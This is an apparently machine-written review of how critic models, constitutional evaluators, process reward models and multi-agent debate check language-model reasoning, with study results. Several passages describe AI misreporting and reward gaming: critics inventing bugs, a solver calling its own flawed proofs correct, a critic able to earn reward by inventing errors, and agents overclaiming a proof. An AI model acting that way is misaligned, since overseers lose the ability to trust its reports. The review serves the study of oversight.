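# Model critique, constitutional evaluation and process reward models as external checks on the reasoning of language models

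## Why check a language model's reasoning from outside?

Model critique, constitutional evaluation and process reward models are three ways of using a second system to check the reasoning that a language model writes down. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. On a question that takes several steps, a model usually does better if it writes out the steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In this report, the solver is the model that writes the solution, and a checker is any model that judges it.

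Take a small case. A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 60 rolls and splits the rest equally between two shops. How many rolls does each shop get? A solver writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 rolls.
2. 96 − 60 = 46 rolls left.
3. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 rolls for each shop.

Step 2 is wrong. The baker has 36 rolls left, not 46, so each shop should get 18. Step 3 correctly halves the number from step 2, but its answer is wrong because that number was wrong. This is called error propagation, and it happens because the model generates each new step from the text so far, which now includes "46". No leading model of 2026 would get this sum wrong, but the same thing can happen on problems that are hard for a given model.

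How often an error in the reasoning leads to a wrong answer depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had solved correctly. They altered one step of each solution, cut off everything after it and made the model continue from there. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model mostly ignored the altered step and gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it gave a wrong answer in 40.9%. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, since human readers of a random sample put the rate at 24% where the automatic labels had 44%, but even 24% is well above the GSM8K rate. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in multi-step arithmetic, as they had on GSM8K, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time. Errors a quarter of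 the way through a solution led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through, partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect.

Those errors were planted. For errors that models make by themselves, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% for steps that follow an erroneous one. Some of that gap may exist only because hard problems produce several errors each. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studied a very small reasoning model on competition mathematics and found that errors often start early and then grow through steps that each look coherent. Such errors are hard to catch by comparing each line with the one before it, because that check finds only one bad line among many good ones.

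### Right answers from wrong steps

If the baker's question were instead "Does each shop get at least 15 rolls?", a solver making the same mistake would still correctly answer yes. Anyone grading only the final answer would mark the solution correct.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for right answers with faulty reasoning in 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, and 24 of those contained a false step. Most of these errors were harmless because they were later repaired, appeared only in a side remark, or did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One was for a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The solution's explanation was that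 the frequency goes down because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

Two in 154 is a low rate, and smaller models look much worse, although the studies measure flaws differently. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the right answers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it used its own score, which may well count flaws that a physicist would accept. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a figure of 51.8% for invalid reasoning with right answers on olympiad-level mathematics. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, looked instead at solutions with at least one step unfaithful to the text, and found that 49.5% of them still ended in the correct answer. The rate depends on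 the model, the problem and the definition of a flaw, but none of these results lets a reader infer sound steps from a right answer. This matters most when nobody has the answer to compare with, because a reader can then judge a solution only by its steps.

### Can the solver check itself?

The simplest remedy would be to ask the model to review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, with no outside information. On a sample of 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed on GSM8K, but on a set of common-sense questions it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues showed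 that some of those gains came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so answers that were already right were never changed. Without the correct answers, those gains disappeared. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was correct.

That result is now history, and it needs updating in two ways.

Training is one factor in whether a model corrects its own errors. Many models are now trained to reason at length, which rewards them for recovering from mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without reasoning training often fixed the error when it came from the user but left it alone when it appeared to be their own. Their accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error appeared to be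 their own. Reasoning models showed almost no such gap. Jia and Mu found something similar on BIG-Bench Hard, where a reasoning-trained model about the same size as Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer because of a planted error in 16.8% of cases. They filtered that model's solutions differently, so the comparison with Gemma is rough.

Simply asking a model to review its answer now often helps. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found gains on every benchmark they tried when they pooled results across models. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check: Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%. Gemini 3 Pro, which started much higher, went from 80.9% to 82.3% on a set of difficult open-ended problems. Revision still introduces errors, though. On one multiple-choice set, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75%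 of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why a strong solver can lose by this. Let A be the solver's accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and h the share of right answers that it ruins. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h.

Suppose a solver reviewing its own work corrects 40% of its wrong answers (r) and spoils 4% of its right ones (h). Over 1,000 questions, a solver that starts at 60% accuracy gains 160 right answers and loses 24, while one that starts at 95% gains 20 and loses 38. Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading-comprehension test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on causal inference. The unqualified claim in the 2023 title therefore no longer holds, but self-review can still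 lower accuracy, and the risk grows as the solver improves. Reasoning models also rarely change their first answer unprompted. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that over 90% of these models' reflections after a first answer just confirm it.

### Three checks on the same solution

A critic is a model that writes down what is wrong with another model's output. Given the baker's solution, a good critic would write something like, "Step 2 is wrong. 96 − 60 is 36, so each shop gets 18." Because the critic gives its reason, a person can quickly confirm the verdict or see that the critic is mistaken. In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds.

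A constitutional evaluator judges the solution against a constitution, which is a written set of principles. Suppose one principle reads "Every figure must follow from the question or from an earlier step." The evaluator finds that the solution violates this principle, because 46 does not follow from 96 and 60. If the constitution contained only "Explain each step in plain words", the same solution might pass. The written principles determine what the evaluator looks for, but the evaluating model still has to do the subtraction correctly.

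A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for each step, perhaps 0.98, 0.05 and 0.40, with no explanation. (An outcome reward model would return one number for the whole solution or its answer.) The low second score correctly locates the error. The third score is harder to interpret because, as Lee and Hockenmaier describe, developers train some PRMs on whether each step is correct and others on how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from there. The third step, halving 46, is correct but very unlikely to lead to the right answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoided the question by removing every step after the first wrong one from its dataset.

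### What "external" can mean

Huang and colleagues counted people, other models and tools as sources of external feedback. These sources differ greatly, and even "another model" can mean several things.

The weakest sense of "outside" is a fresh context, where the same model reads the solution in a new conversation as if somebody else had written it. This catches some errors with almost no extra effort, but it misses about nine in ten. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. The 64.5% gap in Tsui's experiment suggests a larger benefit, but it was measured on planted errors, many of them easy.

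A different model may know things that the solver does not, and the choice of model matters. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used an auditor that could not see the right answer and judged only whether the steps supported the conclusion. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to tell good criticism from bad. GPT-5.2's judgments of the same responses showed that Claude tended to give in to whatever the critic said.

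A checker can be a different model from the solver and still belong to the same model family, which is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage. A checker from another family is external in a further sense. How much this helps depends on error correlation, meaning how much more often two models fail on the same items than independent models would. A checker can also be external because it was trained on a different signal. For example, a process reward model (PRM) can start as a copy of the solver and diverge from it because its developers trained it on step-by-step labels, while the solver learned from final answers alone. Such a PRM has learned a different task but still shares most of the solver's knowledge.

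Ground truth comes last. It is the correct answer or verdict, known independently of the models, from a tool or a person. A calculator that returns 36 has no training data in common with any model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. Proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, rank first, followed by executable tests, then physical instruments and simulators. Human experts rank sixth of eight because a person can be misled, and a model's own judgment ranks last.

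Knowing the correct answer helps a checker judge the final answer, but may not help it check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight checkers the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. When the solver's answer was wrong, supplying the correct one raised the share of solutions flagged by 30 percentage points, as expected, since the checkers could simply compare the two. When the answer was right but a step was false, supplying the answer brought no detectable improvement, though this test covered only 24 solutions. The researchers then told the checkers that the solver's wrong answer was correct. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and well below the share when they had none. Checkers can also be given wrong answers by accident, since 16 of the 99 benchmark questions that the team reviewed closely had a faulty reference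 answer.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker can accept wrong reasoning (a false acceptance) or reject correct reasoning (a false rejection). Someone who relies on the checker most wants to know its precision, which here means the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right solutions. Out of 1,000 solutions, 600 are right, and the checker accepts 540 of those and rejects 60. If it also accepts 30% of the 400 wrong solutions, or 120, then 540 of the 660 accepted solutions are right, a precision of 82%. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, or 240, precision drops to 69%. The table adds a checker that accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, and a stronger solver.

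| Solver right | Wrong solutions accepted | Right ones through, per 1,000 | Wrong ones through, per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 60% | 60% | 540 | 240 | 69% |
| 60% | 90% | 540 | 360 | 60% |
| 95% | 30% | 855 | 15 | 98% |

The checker in the third row adds nothing, since the solver alone was right 60% of the time. In the last row, 95 of the 130 solutions the checker flags are right, so almost three in four flags are false alarms, even though the rest of the row looks excellent. A system that discards or rewrites every flagged solution will therefore do a lot of harm, for the same reason that self-revision can hurt a strong solver.

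Each error rate means little without the other. In the physics study, with no answer supplied, DeepSeek-V4 Flash falsely accepted under 3% of the faulty solutions, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, including 92% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 falsely rejected about 4% of the sound solutions and falsely accepted 27% of the faulty ones, close to the rates in the first row of the table.

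The false acceptance rate also depends on both the checker and the solver. A checker may miss 30% of one solver's errors and 60% of another's if the second solver tends to make mistakes the checker would also make.

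## Can one model find another's errors by criticising them?

A critic names a flaw and its location, such as the subtraction in the baker's second step. A person can then use the criticism to decide whether to accept the solution, a judge (usually another model) can use it to reach a verdict, or the solver can use it to revise its answer.

The harm from a mistaken criticism depends on who acts on it. A person who knows the subject loses only a few minutes rejecting it, but a solver may follow it and spoil a right answer, as the Claude model that gave in to whatever its critic said probably would. A critic should therefore be judged on both the share of real errors it finds (recall) and the share of its criticisms that are correct (precision). As with false acceptances and false rejections, neither figure is very informative without the other.

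### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is now outdated, but its designers met most of the problems that designers of later critic models had to solve. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on human ratings, pushing the model towards the answers people preferred when they compared several. This works only if the raters notice what is wrong with an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, therefore trained CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code for the raters to read.

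A rater who has overlooked a bug cannot tell that the critique has overlooked it too. To get around this, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had caught it in review. In one example, they changed a function that returned n separate empty lists so that it returned the same list n times, and a change to one list would change them all. To keep the bugs hard, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. They then rated several critiques of the same code side by side, knowing which bug had been planted. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agree less when they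 have no known bug to look for.

On code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On planted bugs the figure was above 80%. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes over each example, yet the models caught more bugs than they did. (McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely beat the models.)

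The critics also invented bugs, and did so far more often than people. The two tendencies go together, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a dial for this trade-off. The system searched over 28 candidate critiques, scored each by

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised,

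and kept the best. A larger bonus gives longer critiques that find more and invent more. McAleese and colleagues could not say where to set the dial, because that would have meant repeating the whole training of the solver at each setting. Adding a person worked better than turning the dial. Contractors who started from the critic's draft caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and passed on fewer invented ones, and deleting some of the critic's comments was a common part of their work.

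The critic was also useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", then sent the answers it criticised to human reviewers along with the critiques. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered a "flawless" answer's rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the critic had selected suspicious answers for review, though making that selection is much of a critic's purpose.

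### Checking the criticisms

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used a model to remove a critic's invented errors, a job that a person had done for CriticGPT. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to build a solver that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key. They first trained a critic, which they call a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and the critic earned a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs.

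A critic can earn the full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it a 0 and listing errors that do not exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed errors are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the critic's reward for its score by the meta-verifier's mark, so a right score with invented reasons earned little. The average quality of the critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier produced those figures, and the critic had just been trained to raise its marks. The accuracy of the critic's scores did not change.

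The critic's score then became the reward for training the solver. At this stage Shao and colleagues noticed that a solver asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore made the solver append an assessment of its own proof, and paid for honesty:

reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-assessment.

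The critic supplies the proof's score. The accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the distance between the self-score and the critic's score. A solver that rates a hopeless proof as perfect gets 0. If it rates the proof as hopeless and gives the right reasons, it gets 0.24. Only a sound proof with a correct assessment gets 1, so the solver does best by finding and fixing its own errors before submitting the proof.

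As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find, and the critic needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the critic examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier vote on every issue it raised. If the vote upheld enough reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no report raised a valid issue, the proof counted as correct. This procedure entirely replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. However, if the critic misses a flaw on every pass, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

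The final model both wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and for the others it typically identified the real gaps. A model can therefore check its own work effectively, at least on competition problems, if its developers have trained it specifically to find faults.

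### Write, check, revise

Many systems that work on research mathematics now use the same cycle of writing, criticising and rewriting. In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, from February 2026, a generator proposes a proof, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser fixes them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists Aletheia's early results, which other systems have since far surpassed. In a study of 700 questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four open problems without human help. On First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research, it produced six proofs that a majority of the assessors accepted.

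*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system built on the same plan with two agents. The verification agent, which acts as the critic, goes through the proof statement by statement and looks for skipped steps. If the proof never uses one of the theorem's assumptions, the agent checks whether the assumption is unnecessary or an argument is missing. It also looks up every theorem the proof cites to confirm that the theorem exists, that it applies, and that its terms mean the same thing in the original paper as in the proof. The agent returns a rejected proof to the generation agent with comments, and the loop ends when it accepts a proof.

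Under that stopping rule, a critic that rejects most wrong proofs can still let the loop stop at a wrong one. Suppose a solver gets a hard problem right in 5% of its attempts, and the critic accepts 90% of right proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the critic accepts 45 right proofs and 95 wrong ones, so a loop that stops at the first accepted proof stops at a wrong one about two times in three. Revision should improve these odds, because later attempts can use the critic's comments, but the critic can still be too lenient for a loop. Liu reports the same problem in Danus, where many agents build on a shared store of checked facts, and a false lemma that the critic accepts can spoil the work that depends on it.

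### Twelve reviews and one error

The Manin constant is a number attached to an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve central to number theory. Yuri Manin conjectured in 1971 that the constant is always 1 or −1 for the curves in question. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On the Manin Constant*, proved this with heavy use of AI, and their appendix records how they checked the drafts.

On 3 October the AI agents reported that they had solved the conjecture, but the human researchers found that they had proved only a weaker statement. For a later draft, Chi ran twelve separate checks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and none found a mistake. Liu then ran a verification agent called OSVerify on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the draft wrongly claimed that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers. The mistake affected three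 places, and OSVerify suggested a fix. Another OSVerify run, on GPT-6 Astra, found no further mistakes.

The other two accounts of the case give the same number of checks and the same outcome, but each adds a small detail. Liu's notes also list Claude Fable 5.1 as a reviewer. Nie, Ye and colleagues, who built OSVerify, add in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) that human readers had missed the mistake too.

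Twelve clean reports can be weaker evidence than they seem. If each check had independently had a 20% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been about 7% (0.8¹²). Either each check had a very small chance of finding this error, or the checks tended to miss the same things. In the second case, running the same two or three models again does little to help.

The case is also limited as evidence for OSVerify because it concerns one repairable error in one paper, Liu helped to build the tool, and the successful check used both a different model and a different procedure. Liu's notes describe a second case that also supports OSVerify, with more serious errors. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, OpenAI's agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further reviews by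 OpenAI's models found no errors, but OSVerify then caught another that broke the proof. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on eleven mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after correction.

### Proposing errors and confirming them

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them, which an ordinary review does together. An error proposer checks the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text in context, and flags anything that might be wrong. An error validator then classes each possible error separately as not real, minor or substantial. Nie and colleagues run the validator 16 times on each one and record the share of "substantial" verdicts. The system rejects the solution if that share reaches a threshold for any possible error.

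The idea behind the split is that an error is easier to confirm than to find. To test this, Nie and colleagues compared how well gpt-oss-120b, an open model, judged whole solutions to First Proof problems with how well it judged single proposed errors. The model correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one faulty and one sound solution 68% of the time, and a pair of one substantial error and one spurious or minor complaint 90% of the time.

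They then compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 separate judgments of the whole solution. In each case they set the threshold so that the system rejected at most 5% of valid solutions. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each procedure accepted at that setting, again with gpt-oss-120b. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify consist of competition-level problems, and FirstProof-Eval comes from the First Proof research lemmas.

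| Procedure | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 judgments | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

OSVerify also did better than voting on FirstProof-Eval when both used the same amount of computation, so extra computation does not fully explain the gain. More votes helped only up to a point, since they measure a model's judgement more precisely without improving it. The absolute figures are probably somewhat too high, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they tested on, and the sets are small (FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions and 59 invalid ones). They also used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for a model.

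If one solution in twenty is valid, then at the Putnam100 rates a mathematician who checks every accepted solution would read about 13 for each valid one after a vote, about 7 after OSVerify and about 3 with the trained validator.

Checking each step more strictly can also introduce errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 expert-checked proofs. A model reading each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. A stricter agent, required to verify every step, failed to verify three of the valid proofs. Its logic was sound, but the underlying model lacked knowledge of some conventions of the field, which give certain objects unstated properties.

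### Ninety-nine per cent on economics papers

Mathematics suits this kind of checking unusually well, so results from an empirical subject are also useful. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich had AI systems write 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of some policy. Paying experts to read them all would have been too expensive. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark that tests whether models could check them. It starts from a codebook that classifies the errors such a paper can contain, and measures the share of known errors that a checker detects. A paper might report a significant effect of 15 percentage points and name the dataset and statistical method used to find it. A good checker should test whether each part of that claim is true.

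Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 combinations of models and settings. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, became the first to find 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single known error. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as careless papers usually do. The figure also covers only the kinds of error in the codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to keep revising. The checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable for a user to judge from it which papers still need a human reader.

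The recall figure also leaves out false complaints. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott separately had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. There is therefore no matching figure for how often the complaints of the model with 99% recall are true. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 papers contain an error and that a checker with 99% recall also complains wrongly about 30% of the sound ones. It would flag 198 faulty papers and 240 sound ones. CriticGPT's trade-off between finding and inventing bugs is a reason not to assume that the number of sound papers flagged is small.

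### When there is no single flaw to name

The results are very different on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark in which models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

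The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time, using a score for each proposal from a researcher who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the models' ranking means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is probably real. Baig and colleagues think future models could close it.

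GPT-5.6 Sol found 99% of the single errors in economics papers but scored near chance on *TASTE*, so general ability does not explain the contrast with CRED.

A better explanation is that a reader can check an error in a proof or a regression in isolation. A reader who is told that the power series does not always have rational coefficients can confirm it without redoing the rest of the proof, and one confirmed substantial error is enough to reject the proof as written. Research proposals are different because both proposals in a pair may have real weaknesses, and the better one may have more of them if its central idea is stronger. Even with a perfect list of flaws, a model would still have to weigh them against each proposal's strengths. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do this badly. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention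 to how directly each one answered it. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

Agreement among experts also matters because their judgments supply both the training signal and the test. McAleese and colleagues needed planted bugs partly because raters agreed more when they knew what to look for, and DeepSeek's critic began with proofs that mathematicians had scored. In *TASTE*, the researchers' agreement before discussion was only 53%. Some of the disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which a critic could help with. Some was about whether a technique would work, and a critic could not find that answer because it did not exist yet. The labels record what experienced people preferred, so a model that disagrees with them may occasionally be right.

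*TASTE* asks for a preference rather than a flaw that someone could confirm, so it does not test criticism alone. A model might do better if it only had to find the false assumption in a proposal, which a researcher could check in a few minutes. But code and proofs also contain errors that are hard to point to. McAleese and colleagues warn that a complex bug may be spread across many lines and be difficult to locate or explain, and their short code samples did not test for such bugs.

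## Does debate between models do better than a vote?

In multi-agent debate, each model solves the problem and critiques the other models' solutions. Most debates use several copies of one model, called agents, which give different answers because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

### The protocol and its first results

Most later tests build on the protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), by Du, Li and colleagues. In the first round, each agent answers the question alone. In the second, each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and is told to use them as additional information to update its own answer. Later rounds repeat this with the latest answers. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer is usually taken as the final one.

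In one of the paper's examples, two agents are asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent treated the number of rubies as unknown, tried out some values and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. In the second round, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds as well, which gave 560. In the third round, it also answered 595.

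Du and colleagues tested debate with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. They mainly used three agents and two rounds, and only 100 questions for most tasks. Accuracy on arithmetic with six numbers rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% after debate. On GSM8K it rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, from 63.9% to 71.1%. Debate sometimes reached the right answer even when every agent had started with a wrong one, but the agents also sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

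### Two controls

Debate gives the system more computation and more answers to choose from, as well as other agents' arguments. An improvement over a single answer therefore does not show that the arguments helped.

One control for debate is a majority vote over independent answers. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and the agents' errors are independent. A majority of three agents is then right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%, without any agent reading another's answer. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller, but a debate is still only worth running if it improves accuracy more than the vote does.

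The other control is solitary reflection, in which each agent gets as many extra turns as in a debate but sees only its own earlier answer. This control matters because revision alone can raise or lower accuracy, as the experiments on self-review showed.

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote and with a single agent's reflection. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8%, the vote 69.0% and reflection 72.1%. On GSM8K, the vote scored 81.0%, and debate's four-point lead was within the margin of error. Debate also had a larger budget, generating at least six answers while the vote counted three.

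*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens. Three agents debated for three rounds, while the vote was over nine independent answers from the same small model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, but its lead over the vote was indistinguishable from zero on both. On a set of common-sense questions, the vote won by 2.3 points. Debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but voting improved accuracy at least as much and needed far fewer tokens in total, because no agent had to reread a growing transcript.

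### Why talking may not raise the average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared several forms of debate with a vote among the first answers of five copies of a model. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.0% alone, 69.9% with the best form of debate and 72.4% with the vote. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%, but the vote's lead over debate came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and that form of debate scored 76%. The two were level on the other six benchmarks.

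Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading a round of answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five agents starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. Each agent reads all five answers, its own included. On average three are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, which is still 60%. If four happen to be right, the belief in the right answer rises to 67%, and if only two are right it falls to 53%. In general, for an agent with total weight w and belief p in the right answer that reads n answers,

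expected new belief = (w × p + n × p) / (w + n) = p.

In this model, the changes in an agent's belief during debate cancel out on average, so its expected belief stays the same. Such a process is called a martingale. A vote still helps because, with enough voters, a small lead for the right answer makes the majority almost certain to choose it. A vote after the debate can be less reliable than one before it, because agents that start alike and read the same answers all shift in the same direction.

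The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the answers an agent reads are on average as good as its own, which holds for copies of one model that all read one another. The second is that the agent counts answers without weighing the arguments for them. The second assumption matters most, because the case for debate is that sound arguments should persuade more often than unsound ones. If they do, the average belief in the correct answer should rise.

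In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. Choi and colleagues then prevented agents from changing an answer once it was right, and Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%, well above the vote's 54%. Applying that rule requires knowing the correct answers. A rule that doesn't require this, under which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, raised the average accuracy of two-round debate to 76.3%, just short of the vote.

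*When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates do not always follow the model, and finds that how much debate helps depends on how often the agents' first proposals include a right answer. This suggests that debate mostly selects among answers the agents have already proposed, though Du and colleagues saw exceptions.

### Who convinced whom

Batra, Thukral and colleagues applied both controls to newer models in *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026). They wrote or collected 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Three copies of one model answered each question, then went through three rounds of either debate or reflection. The reflection prompts were the same as the debate prompts but left out the other copies' answers.

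| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus first vote, in points | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus reflection, in points | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Changed answers already settled before the reasoning: debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already settled before the reasoning: reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

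Debate raised accuracy by about one point over the first vote, though Llama's gain was only half a point and could be chance. Llama's gain over reflection was larger, but only because reflection had lowered its accuracy. The comparison with reflection was inconclusive for the other two models. These group results exclude questions with numerical answers, so they do not cover arithmetic, where debate was much more accurate than the vote in Du's tests.

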